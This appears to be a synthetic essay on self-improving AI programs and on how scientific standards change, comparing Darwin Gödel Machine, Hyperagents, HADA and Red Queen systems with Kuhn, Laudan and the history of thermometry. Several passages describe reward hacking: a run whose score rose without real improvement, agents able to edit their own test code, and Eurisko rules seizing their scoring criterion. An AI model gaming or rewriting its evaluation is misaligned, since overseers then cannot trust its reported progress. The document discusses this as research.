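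Bolouri and colleagues had instructed the Planner to treat high quality with low diversity as stagnation, and to respond with radical mutations or very different parents. Those instructions were meant to produce this kind of recovery, although one run can't show that the population would have stayed narrow without them. A third run kept a broad mixture of rewards throughout, with no such takeover.

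The researchers also doubled the card runs from 15 generations to 30, and extended the others from 6 to 10. Habitats kept its lead in diversity, which settled at around 0.6 in the card world. This doesn't show that the system kept producing new ideas, because the measure compares agents that exist at the same time and would stay just as high if the population were cycling through old ones. The Mutator receives a list of recent rewards that it must not duplicate, which discourages exact repeats but not close variants.

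Much of the variety seems to come from the language models. When the researchers replaced the usual model with a stronger one, Gemini 4 Argon, final diversity in the card world was 62% higher, at 0.80. The model does not learn during a run, so it is fixed, like the survival rule, the instructions, the training method and the environment. Bolouri and colleagues say they cannot claim unbounded evolution because their environments, interfaces and run lengths are bounded.

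### A program that edits its own code

Habitats rewrites rewards but never changes the procedure it uses to rewrite them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took a step toward a system that changes its own improvement procedure. Its program tests each change to itself, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof that the change would help.

It starts with one coding agent, built from a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The program then repeats this cycle:

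1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines its own results on a set of coding problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding problems. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

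Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step for reviewing their own work. Two restricted versions did worse. In one, the original agent made every modification, so improvements to the agents never improved the process of modifying them. In the other, the system kept no archive, and each new agent built only on the latest one.

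The design depends on an assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state, that a higher score on coding problems means an agent is better at editing its own code. This is plausible because editing its own code is also a coding problem. The assumption would not hold for an agent that writes poetry, since writing better poems doesn't make it better at changing its code.

### Editing the improver

The follow-up, *Hyperagents*, which first appeared in March 2026 and was revised in November, drops that assumption. In the earlier design, a hand-written step that no agent could alter determined how each agent analysed its results and what kind of improvement it proposed. The new design, by Zhang and colleagues, puts two agents into one editable program. A *task agent* does the work, and a *meta agent* modifies both the task agent and itself.

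They tested it on several kinds of work. In paper review, the task agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robot design, it writes a reward function, a simulated four-legged robot trains on it, and a fixed measure scores the robot's movement. The agents practised on walking, and the final test was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. The results are medians from five runs of 100 iterations:

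| Version | Paper review, accuracy | Robot rewards, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent makes every change | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unaltered | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review make the gain look larger than it is. Tossing a coin would get about half of the decisions right, and one later agent that accepted 99% of papers scored 49%. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. A large part of the rise to 0.71 may come from learning to use that format, which the restricted versions usually failed to do.

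The results still support the claim that both parts matter, since every version used the same language model and ran for the same number of iterations. But the difference between Hyperagents and the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. An editable improvement procedure could save researchers the work of adapting the system to each task, but the test didn't show that it could do this better than they did.

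### Does a better improver work elsewhere?

If the meta agents had become better at improving things, their skill should carry over to unfamiliar work. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the paper and robot runs and gave them 50 iterations to build a grader for Olympiad mathematics. They kept the meta agents fixed during this test, so any difference would come from what the agents had already learned.

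Together, the experienced meta agents and their task agents raised the grader's accuracy by 0.63, compared with a median gain of 0.0 for the original meta agent. Transferring only the experienced meta agent produced a gain of 0.62, while transferring only the experienced task agent produced 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedure.

The starting graders again failed to use the required format, and random guessing among the four possible grades would be right a quarter of the time, so some of the 0.63 comes from fixing the format. But the experienced meta agents could make that fix within 50 iterations, which the original meta agent usually couldn't.

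The experienced meta agents had set up a record of past scores and a file of notes without being told to. In one case, a change to the paper reviewer made it accept 94% of papers, and accuracy fell to 52%. The agent recorded this in its notes as an overcorrection and proposed stricter grounds for rejection in the next version. Keeping scores and notes is useful for almost any task, which helps to explain why these habits transferred.

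Experience seems to give meta agents a head start more than it raises the score they eventually reach. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 iterations, those with experience reached 0.64 and those without reached 0.61, but the difference was not significant.

### Letting the program choose its parents

In the main experiments, no agent could change the rule for choosing parents from the archive. Zhang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which the rule began as random choice and the newest agent could rewrite it. Random choice scored an average of 0.428 across the paper and robot tests, the editable rule 0.491 and the researchers' own rule 0.532. None of these differences was significant.

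In every run, the agents replaced random choice with versions of a well-known formula that adds a bonus for rarely tried options. Later they added rewards for diversity and a way to detect stagnation. They had rediscovered sensible methods, but making another part of a system editable doesn't automatically improve it, and the extra complexity may have made these methods less reliable than the hand-written rule.

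The choice of parents is close to the top of the ladder of levels, because it determines which changes have descendants. But the agents' new rules still relied on scores from a fixed evaluator. Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator outside the program for safety, to prevent agents from gaming their own evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They acknowledge that this limits how far the program can modify itself.

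Even a fixed evaluator can be a poor measure. The course page *Darwin Godel Machine* describes a Darwin Gödel Machine run in which the score rose without the intended improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Hyperagents* that safety increasingly depends on how faithfully the evaluation reflects what people want.

The boundary around an evaluator can also be unclear. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes HADA, a similar system that designs optimisation algorithms. A "hyper agent" edits itself and a task agent, and the task agent edits the algorithm. Each new version undergoes the same evaluation as the original. But the project that the agents may edit includes the testing code, so an agent might be able to alter the test as well as the algorithm. The scoring formula could stay the same while the code that supplies its numbers changed.

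### Does any system edit its own top-level evaluator?

Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, argue that reports on self-improving systems need to record which component changes and which evaluation stays fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey, finds that nearly all such systems evolve one component and freeze the rest. It names a few that let the evaluation change.

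The closest case to an editable evaluator is *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). The system evolves both agents that write code, papers or proofs and agents that judge their work.

The run is divided into periods, and in each one a single frozen judge scores all the work. Meanwhile, the program tests possible replacements on a fixed set of examples that people or objective tests have already labelled. For proofs, the labels are grades from human markers. At the end of the period, the judge with the best test result takes over, and the program erases the scores that depended on the old judge.

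The program uses a cautious estimate of each judge's accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values given the results so far, to avoid promoting a judge that was just lucky. Suppose the current judge got 80 of 100 examples right, and a challenger got 9 of 10. The challenger's success rate is higher, but its cautious estimate is about 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the current judge, so the current judge stays.

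The evaluator in this system can therefore change, but it is now subject to the exam, and the agents can't edit the exam or the program that runs it. Iacob and colleagues chose the exam because an evaluator that approved its own successors could drift away from human standards.

The exam isn't always the only criterion for choosing a judge. The researchers found that a judge from an ordinary search, with no evolving evaluator, accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. In their own system, whenever a new judge took over, they added a second test that rewarded challengers for rejecting AI-written papers the previous judge had accepted. The resulting judge accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the real decisions. The criterion changed during the run, but the researchers had written the rule for changing it, and the system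 supplied only the papers.

A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of papers by writers that evolved with these judges, against 21.8% for writers from the ordinary search. Each reviewer accepted more papers from the first group, including the three reviewers that came from other systems. The results for proofs were weaker. The best evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a system that people had designed. But without the Red Queen system's own grader on the panel, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

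Other work from 2026 places similar limits on change. *EvoRS* (September 2026) describes a reward system that edits itself while a model trains. Its instructions separate a "Stable Core", which includes the main objective and the primary reward, from an "Adaptive Shell" of smaller criteria. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also describes Escher-Loop, whose agents refine themselves against an evolving benchmark. However, a benchmark can become harder or broader even if the agents cannot decide what counts as success.

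None of these systems can freely rewrite the standard that ultimately determines what it keeps, partly because researchers need a measure the system can't alter to show that it has improved. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey from August 2026, recommends fixed benchmarks and separate evaluators for this purpose. But a system could still rewrite its whole selection rule if researchers used the fixed measure only to track its results, with no effect on the run.

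### What stayed fixed, and how long progress lasted

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed | Who set the fixed part | How long progress or variety lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | Reward functions | Survival rule, instructions, training method, environment, language model | The researchers and the makers of the simulations and model | Varied populations for up to 30 generations |
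| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | Language model, step that proposes improvements, choice of parents, coding tests | The researchers and the makers of the model and tests | Gains over runs of 80 iterations |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent, and in one test the choice of parents | Language model, tasks, evaluator | The researchers, the makers of the model and tests, and the people whose decisions served as answers | Plateau within a few hundred iterations |
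| HADA | Optimisation algorithm, task agent, hyper agent | Choice of parents, scoring formula, language model | The researchers and the makers of the model and test problems | Runs of 100 steps |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Working agents, judges and the agent that edits them | Exam for judges, scoring program | The researchers and the people who labelled the exam | Coding still improving after the comparison search stalled |

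Only Habitats measured variety directly. The other systems measured scores, which can rise through many small refinements of one idea or stay level while a program tries new ideas. Runs of 80 or 100 steps are also too short to show much about endless invention. Sakana AI's post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the system improved more with more computing power. The later plateau in Hyperagents is a reason not to assume that this continues.

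Zhang and colleagues suggest that the plateau may come from the fixed tasks and evaluation, and that evolving both could sustain progress. The Red Queen system offers some support. Its best coder passed 82.1% of a set of long software tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search guided by a fixed evaluator. The two were level at first, but the fixed-evaluator search stopped improving while Red Queen continued. However, Iacob and colleagues attribute the gain to adding a code reviewer's judgements to the ordinary tests. This extra feedback might have helped even if the reviewer had never changed.

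Their robot experiment isolates the effect of change somewhat better. Five searches always judged reward functions by how well a robot walked forwards, while five others placed a progressively larger obstacle in the robot's path. When the researchers then asked for a jumping robot, all five searches with the obstacle succeeded, compared with three of those without it. The sample was small, and the researchers planned the obstacles themselves. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), calls it preliminary and says longer searches are needed to learn how far the approach can go.

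## Has science advanced by changing its aims and standards?

The self-improving programs of 2025 and 2026 all kept some standard that they couldn't freely rewrite, and their runs were too short to show whether they needed to rewrite it. Scientists, by contrast, have been producing theories and instruments, and arguing about how to judge them, for centuries. If they had to change their standards to keep making discoveries, that would be strong evidence that a fixed standard isn't enough.

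### Standards that come with a theory

The historian Thomas Kuhn made the best-known case that scientific standards change. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used *paradigm* to mean the theories, methods and model solutions that scientists in a field share. *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (Sankey, 1996) quotes Kuhn's claim that paradigms are the source of a field's methods, problems and "standards of solution". Scientists who change paradigms therefore also change some of the standards they would use to compare the old paradigm with the new one.

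Critics took this to mean that scientists choose theories by "mob psychology". Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, rejected that reading and listed five characteristics of a good theory that scientists generally agree on:

- *Accuracy*: its consequences match existing experiments and observations.
- *Consistency*: it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related things.
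- *Scope*: its consequences reach well beyond what it was designed to explain.
- *Simplicity*: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- *Fruitfulness*: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed connections between known ones.

Scientists who accept the whole list can still disagree. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' motions, where Ptolemy had put the Earth. His system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary Earth to explain why stones fall and how water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on the task. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either, but explaining the general pattern of its motion, including why it sometimes seems to move backwards,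 required one circle per planet for Copernicus and two for Ptolemy.

Even when scientists compare two theories on accuracy, each theory may do better on some facts. The oxygen theory of burning explained changes in weight, which supporters of the older phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more, and Kuhn holds that they could disagree about this without breaking any rule.

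The philosopher Samir Okasha has argued that the problem is worse than Kuhn thought. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. Then A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting criteria gives no winner. Okasha used a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to show that no method of combining such rankings can meet certain desirable conditions. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains this argument and responds by re-examining the personal judgement that Kuhn thought scientists bring to the choice. Scientists may also escape the problem if they can say *how much* more accurate one theory is than another, because the theorem assumes that they have only the rankings.

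Kuhn called his five criteria "values". *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects that this word suggests people can choose the criteria as they please and agree to disagree. If scientists have good reasons for preferring accurate theories, accuracy is more than a shared taste.

### Theories, methods and aims that correct one another

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan tried to explain how scientists could have good reasons for changing their standards. According to Sankey, Laudan started from an older account with three levels. In that account, scientists who disagree about facts turn to shared methods, and those who disagree about methods turn to shared aims. But if they disagree about aims, they have nothing higher to turn to. A computer program with a hierarchy of objectives has the same problem at the top level.

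Laudan replaced the ladder with a "reticulated", or net-like, model. Aims can still justify methods, and methods theories, but justification can also run in the other direction. For example, once doctors learn that many patients feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient, they have a reason to test new drugs against such pills. This fact changes their method but not their aim of finding drugs that work.

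Facts and methods can also count against an aim by showing that nobody can reach it, and the hope of certain knowledge may be an example. Lugg (1984), in *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, reviews an earlier book in which Laudan says that *infallibilism*, the belief that science can reach certainty, crumbled in the 1820s and 1830s. Lugg doubts Laudan's explanation. Scientists had returned to bold hypotheses well before they gave up on certainty, and at first they did not consider hypotheses less secure than other conclusions. So the method seems to have changed before the aim, but it remains unclear why scientists gave up the aim.

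### Light and the weightless ether

Laudan's main example is a change in how scientists judged claims about things nobody can see. In the eighteenth century, Isaac Newton's remarks on method had enormous authority. They encouraged distrust of hypotheses, although, according to an article from the Pari Center, the remarks were hard to combine into a consistent philosophy.

Newton's followers insisted on the *vera causa*, or "true cause", rule. Laudan (1993), in *Waves, Particles, Independent Tests and the Limits of Inductivism*, explains that by the early nineteenth century this rule let scientists propose an unseen thing only if all its properties also belonged to observable things. The particle theory of light met this standard because its particles, though too small to see, otherwise behaved much like ordinary objects and obeyed Newton's laws.

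According to the rival theory, light is a wave. Physicists of the time thought a wave had to travel through something, so they proposed an *ether*, an elastic fluid that filled all space and had no weight. Nobody had ever observed a weightless body. The physicist David Brewster complained that the ether was "invisible, intangible, imponderable".

Meanwhile the wave theory was explaining more and more. Around 1800 Thomas Young used it to account for the colours of thin films, but he couldn't explain polarisation. Augustin Fresnel explained it by supposing that the waves vibrate at right angles to the direction of travel. His theory also implied that the shadow of a disc would have a bright spot at its centre, which experiment confirmed. In the early 1830s William Rowan Hamilton used Fresnel's work to predict that some crystals would spread a ray of light into a cone, and Humphrey Lloyd observed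 this within a year. By the late 1830s most scientists preferred the wave theory.

Laudan argues that before they could accept it, they had to change their standard. William Whewell, one of the theory's leading supporters, attacked the *vera causa* rule as an obstacle to discovery. He defended the *method of hypothesis*, which judges a theory by its consequences, especially surprising ones, whatever unseen things it proposes. The two standards favour different theories:

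| Standard | Particle theory | Wave theory |
|---|---|---|
| Do its unseen things have only familiar properties? | Yes | No, the ether has no weight |
| Has it made surprising predictions that came true? | None to match the wave theory's | Yes, including the bright spot and the cone of light |

Changing the standard reversed the ranking, as changing the selection rule did for the two battery cells.

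Supporters of the wave theory used the new standard to justify the theory and the theory's success to recommend the standard. This was not simply circular, because anyone could see the bright spot, including people who rejected the ether. They could deny that it proved the ether existed, but they had to admit that the wave theory had predicted it correctly. Evidence that both sides accepted therefore gave them a reason to reconsider the rule.

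### Did the standard really change?

The philosopher Peter Achinstein thinks both sides reasoned the same way all along. On his account, supporters of the wave theory began by assuming that light was almost certainly either a wave or a stream of particles. They then argued that the particle theory was very improbable, which left the wave theory. Suppose they were 98% sure that one of the two theories was true, and the evidence reduced the particle theory's probability to 3%. The wave theory would then have a probability of at least 95%, even if it had predicted nothing surprising.

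Laudan replies that the list of options was incomplete, because some theories treated light as a fluid. There were also several wave theories, with different kinds of ether, so refuting the particle theory couldn't show which wave theory was right. And if surprising predictions added almost nothing, it is hard to see why Lloyd announced his result in triumph.

Laudan makes a good case that predictions mattered. But the winning side, the wave theorists, still used some older reasoning. They objected that the particle theory needed a force that did not depend on the mass and shape of the object bending the light, unlike any known force acting at a distance. This is an argument from familiar experience, like the complaint about weightless ether. So scientists probably still cared whether a proposed thing was familiar, but no longer treated unfamiliarity as enough to reject a theory.

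Lugg's broader worry is that Laudan relies more on what scientists said about method than on what they did. Many eighteenth-century scientists speculated boldly despite the official distrust of hypotheses. In the nineteenth century, Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation and Robert Koch's on anthrax stayed close enough to observation to satisfy any Newtonian. Lugg suggests that one official method may simply exaggerate caution and the other boldness, when scientists always need both.

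Laudan's own history gives some support to this suggestion. He holds that the method of hypothesis flourished in the seventeenth century, declined in the eighteenth and then returned. If so, scientists partly revived an old standard instead of inventing a new one. Historians also disagree about how much the predictions mattered at the time. *State of the field*, a review of research on the subject, cites opposing accounts of the bright spot.

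Discovery may not have depended on the change, either. Laudan describes a sizeable group of scientists, including George Airy and Baden Powell, who used the mathematics of the wave theory without fully accepting the ether. They could calculate and experiment with it while keeping the old rule about what to believe. Physicists abandoned the ether in the twentieth century but still use waves to describe light, so this caution looks reasonable in hindsight. Although the new standard helped scientists recognise a theory that predicted well, it was less reliable as a guide to what exists.

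Another change followed. Whewell and the astronomer John Herschel thought successful predictions could prove a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* contrasts this with the twentieth-century philosopher Karl Popper's view that no theory can be proved, and that one that survives its tests should be accepted only tentatively.

### Can changing standards count as progress?

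Suppose Brewster says physics got worse in the 1830s because it accepted a weightless fluid, and Whewell says it improved because it predicted more. Each is right by his own standard. John Worrall's *The Value of a Fixed Methodology* (1988) argues that Laudan can't say more than this. If every standard may change, we can call science progressive only by the standards we hold now. Worrall says (quoted by Sankey) that without a fixed core of principles, Laudan's model "collapses into relativism", the view that no standard is better than another.

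Laudan answered in 1989 that continuing to use a standard doesn't justify it. Astrologers might follow the same rules for three thousand years without giving anyone a reason to trust those rules. A relativist can ask what justifies our methods whether or not they have ever changed, so we need evidence that some methods work better than others.

Laudan explains what such evidence would look like by treating each method as a conditional statement. "Judge theories by their surprising predictions" becomes "if you want theories that will go on predicting new results, judge them by their surprising predictions". The historical record can help to decide whether this is true. To take invented figures, suppose scientists accepted 20 theories for their surprising predictions and 20 because they mentioned only familiar things. If 15 theories in the first group and five in the second went on to predict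 something new, that would favour judging theories by their surprising predictions.

To draw this conclusion, we must assume that methods which served an aim better in the past will probably continue to do so. Laudan proposes this as a rule that supporters of rival methods could all accept. Worrall replies that any such justification must end in principles that we assert without further argument. Sankey grants that a sceptic can always ask for another reason, but thinks Laudan can reject the demand, because nobody could learn from experience without trusting it to some extent.

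Laudan's rule closely resembles the fixed core that Worrall wanted, though Laudan says no rule is immune to revision in principle. Both philosophers need something to stay fixed during each comparison, but they differ over whether it must be the same thing every time. Scientists might keep an aim fixed while they improve a method, then use what the method reveals to revise the aim. Each step could be reasonable, yet after enough steps nothing would remain of the original standard.

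Worrall's objection has more force against a change of aim than against a change of method. Laudan's rule for comparing methods takes the aim as given. We can use it to judge which method produces more predictions, but not whether we should value prediction more than, say, certainty. Laudan's model lets us reject an aim that nobody can reach, but many other aims may remain.

### How the thermometer overruled the hand

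The history of thermometers shows more clearly how people can use a standard to build a better one. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*. The HPS Podcast, which interviewed him about it, describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the inquiry's results to correct that position.

People who built the first instruments for comparing hot and cold had no thermometers to check them against, but they could check them by touch. If the liquid in a glass tube consistently stands higher in water that feels hot than in water that feels cold, the tube seems to track what the hand feels. At this stage the device is a *thermoscope*, which shows whether something is hotter or colder but gives no numbers.

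Once people trust the thermoscope in clear cases, they can use it in unclear ones, where it may contradict the hand. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, though the thermoscope gives one reading. People have good reason to trust the instrument over touch, even though they first trusted it because it agreed with their hands. Study questions on the book from NYU mention this example along with Chang's "principle of respect", under which people give an earlier standard some authority over a later one without treating it as infallible.

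Putting numbers on a thermometer required *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. Suppose the liquid stands at 40 millimetres in melting ice and 240 in boiling water. Dividing the 200 millimetres between them into 100 degrees gives 2 millimetres per degree, so a height of 114 millimetres means 37 degrees. Without shared fixed points, nobody could compare readings from two thermometers. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each maker kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in lecture notes from NYU's *Inventing Temperature*).

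But water does not boil at one consistent temperature, even at a fixed air pressure, as a review of Chang's book, *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, notes. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to bring order to thermometry, and Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes a stable boiling point as something scientists had to achieve. They faced another apparent circle, because they needed a fixed point to make a good thermometer and a good thermometer to check the fixed point. A rough instrument was enough to show that boiling water stays at nearly the same temperature, and a better instrument based on that finding could then reveal the small variations.

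This answers part of Worrall's objection. Someone who trusted only their hands could recognise the thermometer as an improvement, because it agreed with them in obvious cases and settled some that their hands couldn't. But Worrall could point out that one standard stayed the same throughout. The lukewarm bowl is evidence against trusting the hands only if we think the same water shouldn't be both warm and cool at once, and that demand for consistency didn't come from the thermometer.

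The early standard also works only over a limited range, since no one can check a furnace by touch. Scientists eventually extended the scale to temperatures at which familiar thermometers didn't work either. At those temperatures, they could compare a new instrument with others or with a theory of heat, but not with the sensations that had started the process.

### Which standards lasted, and what they could decide

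In each of these cases, something changed while something more general stayed the same:

| Case | What changed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Planets | The physics that a theory of the planets had to fit | The demand that it match the planets' observed motions |
| Light | Whether an unfamiliar kind of thing was enough to rule out a theory | The demand that theories agree with experiment |
| Certainty | The hope of infallible knowledge | The use of evidence to choose between theories |
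| Temperature | Whether the hand or the instrument had the final say | The demand that the same water not be both warm and cool |

Even if science has always had a single aim, to explain and predict the world, that aim doesn't determine which explanations scientists should accept. Brewster and Whewell could both have agreed to it and still disagreed about whether to accept a weightless ether, because they disagreed about what makes an explanation acceptable. The aim also leaves open what scientists should explain, since someone could pursue it by spending a lifetime predicting where dust will settle on a desk.

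Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, proposes that science aims at truth and that its methods are reliable ways to reach it. He acknowledges that even with this more definite aim, scientists must use judgement to decide which methods are relevant and how much weight to give each.

A thin aim such as prediction can help scientists decide which methods to keep over a long period, but it seldom helps them decide which theory to accept in a given year. If they always accepted the theory of their most senior colleague, for example, a century of poor predictions would give them a reason to stop.

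These cases are much stronger evidence that science has advanced by changing its methods than by changing its highest aims. The clearest change of aim is the loss of faith in certainty, but even then scientists may still have wanted the truth and only expected less assurance that they had found it. A few cases also can't establish a general rule. eCampusOntario's *The Laws of Scientific Change* reports that historians and philosophers of science have not come to accept any general theory of how science changes.

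### Changes that no one person made

The standards in these cases belonged to communities, and a community can change its standard without any member changing theirs. Suppose seven of ten physicists insist that unseen things have familiar properties, and three care more about surprising predictions. If five of the seven retire and their replacements all prefer predictions, the group now favors predictions eight to two, though nobody has changed their mind. The acceptance of the wave theory presumably involved both persuasion and replacement, and Laudan notes that a few opponents held out for another generation.

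Individuals could also hold both standards at once. Herschel was among the strongest supporters of the *vera causa* rule, yet he wrote in 1827 that no evidence for a hypothesis is stronger than its predicting facts that go against accepted ideas. He could give predictions more weight without replacing his whole standard.

People who kept the old standard could still examine results reached under the new one. Brewster, for example, could look at the bright spot and still object to the ether. A single mind that rewrote its own standard might have no such critic, which limits how far this history supports the claim that AI systems will need evaluators that extend themselves.

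Disagreement also helped ideas survive while they still looked weak. Kuhn points out that if nobody had found reasons other than accuracy to prefer a Sun-centred system, Kepler would never have made it more accurate, and scientists might have forgotten Copernicus's work.

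## Must a fixed goal eventually run out of novelty?

Copernicus's system survived until Kepler could improve it because astronomers disagreed about what made a theory good. An AI system with a single evaluator has no such disagreement, so it might reject a similar idea long before anyone could show its worth. Two papers from 2026 therefore argue that a system whose standards never change is not truly open-ended. Older work in computer science suggests that a system can rewrite almost everything about itself while keeping one top-level standard fixed.

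### Concepts that no evaluator can score yet

Cao and Yang call the difficulty of judging a new concept the *verifier gap*. In its milder form, the standard is clear but the result takes a long time. A drug may need years of trials, for example, but the delay is no reason to change the standard for success. In the severe form, no existing test can measure the concept's value, because people can't state the problems it will help with until they have the concept.

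The argument from the severe form runs as follows:

1. Endless invention requires new concepts, because recombining old ones never leaves the space they define.
2. Much of a new concept's value lies in problems that nobody can state without it.
3. A fixed evaluator can judge a concept only by problems it can already express.
4. A system discards whatever its evaluator doesn't value.
5. So a system with a fixed evaluator will discard concepts it needs, and its invention will run out.

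Cao and Yang apply the third premise even to compression progress, the existing objective they consider closest to what they want. This objective rewards a concept for making experience easier to compress, but only experience of the kind the system already has.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a system must discard what it can't yet value. Under Cao and Yang's test, a concept must remove more symbols from the solutions to a family of problems than it takes to state. Suppose a concept takes 30 symbols to state and shortens each solution by 4. With five problems, it saves 20 symbols and fails. If five more problems turn up later, it saves 40 and passes that part of the test. The test is the same, and the system only had to keep the concept until the new problems arrived. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps low-scoring agents in its archive for a similar reason, and Cao and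 Yang themselves suggest populations of agents that keep apparently useless concepts.

Storage is limited, though, and Cao and Yang warn that a store without regular pruning will fill up with redundant and noisy concepts, while any fixed pruning rule might delete the next "entropy". But losing some valuable concepts is different from running out of them. A publisher who turns down several great novels can still publish good ones every year. Defenders of the argument would have to show that a fixed evaluator's mistakes add up until nothing worthwhile gets through, and Cao and Yang don't show this.

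They could answer that some concepts change the standard of success, so waiting for more problems isn't enough. The system would then have to revise its evaluator, which is risky. Cao and Yang describe Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that applied its rules of thumb to those same rules, including the ones that judged what was worth pursuing. Some rules survived by gaining control of the criterion used to score them.

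Lenat's earlier program, AM, seemed to invent mathematical concepts. He later concluded that much of this came from its programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics. Cao and Yang draw the lesson that an observer's impression of novelty isn't enough, and that researchers should remove a concept and see whether performance suffers. This check is sensible, and researchers could keep it fixed while the concepts change.

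### Purposes that reach a ceiling

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* starts from what a system pays attention to. A battery designer that cares only about storage has no use for data on the colour of the cells. The paper's argument against fixed purposes has these steps:

1. A purpose determines which observations count as data.
2. More data never lowers the best performance a system can reach.
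3. Performance has an upper limit.
4. So performance levels off, however much computing power the system has.
5. After that, only a new purpose can bring new distinctions, by making other observations count.

The third step holds for a task like recognising handwritten digits, where nobody can score above 100%. According to the paper, it always holds when the set of possible data is finite. It fails for Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches, where every value the agent learns raises its expected reward and there is no ceiling.

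The move from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker still, because a system can keep producing new things after its score stops rising. A Go program that plays against equally strong copies of itself wins about half its games at every stage, yet its way of playing can keep changing.

The paper makes a related argument against a design by Di He and colleagues, in which an agent's values form a fixed list of numbers, or *vector*. Each number stands for a need such as health, wealth or peace, and the agent can choose which needs to act on. According to the paper, choosing among existing values never creates a new one, so the agent eventually has no reason to keep learning. The paper repeats He and colleagues' example of monkeys that could make fire by rubbing sticks together but have no value that gives them a reason to.

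The example doesn't show that the monkeys need a new value. If they already like warmth, seeing a fire would give them a reason to make one. They just don't know yet that fire provides something they want. A few broad values can make an enormous number of unfamiliar things worth having, so the argument must also assume that the system will one day run out of new ways to satisfy the values on its list.

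A system that keeps replacing its purposes can also run out of new ones, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose it builds all its purposes from three basic ones, using "and", "or" and "not". The basic purposes sort every possible observation into at most eight groups, according to which of the three admit it as meaningful. The paper requires each new purpose to admit observations that no earlier purpose admitted, so each must add at least one group. The system therefore runs out after at most eight purposes.

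The paper's solution is to let the system's language grow. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent set of mathematical axioms of a very general kind, there is some statement that can be neither proved nor refuted from them. The system can add that statement or its negation as a new axiom. There is another such statement for the enlarged set, so the process can be repeated without end. The paper concedes that this shows only that the sequence *can* continue, and that successive systems need not differ in any way a reader would call progress.

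The system also needs a way to determine when to change purposes. The paper gives it a built-in "meta-telos", a directive to construct new purposes whenever the existing ones stop producing anything new. According to the paper, the architecture fixes this directive but leaves the particular purposes open. A system that removed the directive would lose its reason to extend itself. The paper's case against fixed purposes therefore depends on a fixed meta-objective, and it supports changing only the lower levels of the ladder.

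### Changing the space from one level up

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes creativity that explores a space of possibilities from creativity that transforms the space. A cook who may serve only hot soup can explore thousands of recipes without reaching gazpacho. Dropping the rule about temperature transforms the space and makes gazpacho possible. A fixed goal would seem to prevent this kind of change.

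Wiggins (2006) began to formalise Boden's ideas in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. In this framework, a creative system has rules for what belongs in the space, how to move through it and how to value what it finds. A second search can then explore sets of these rules. If a cook searches among soups, the second search is among the rulebooks a cook could follow. Changing the rulebook transforms the cook's space, but it is ordinary exploration for the second search.

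The restaurant owner could therefore keep the goal of empty bowls while the cook's rules change completely. If customers finished 80% of their bowls in July with the best soup under the old rulebook, and 90% under a rulebook that allows cold soup, the owner would adopt the new rulebook.

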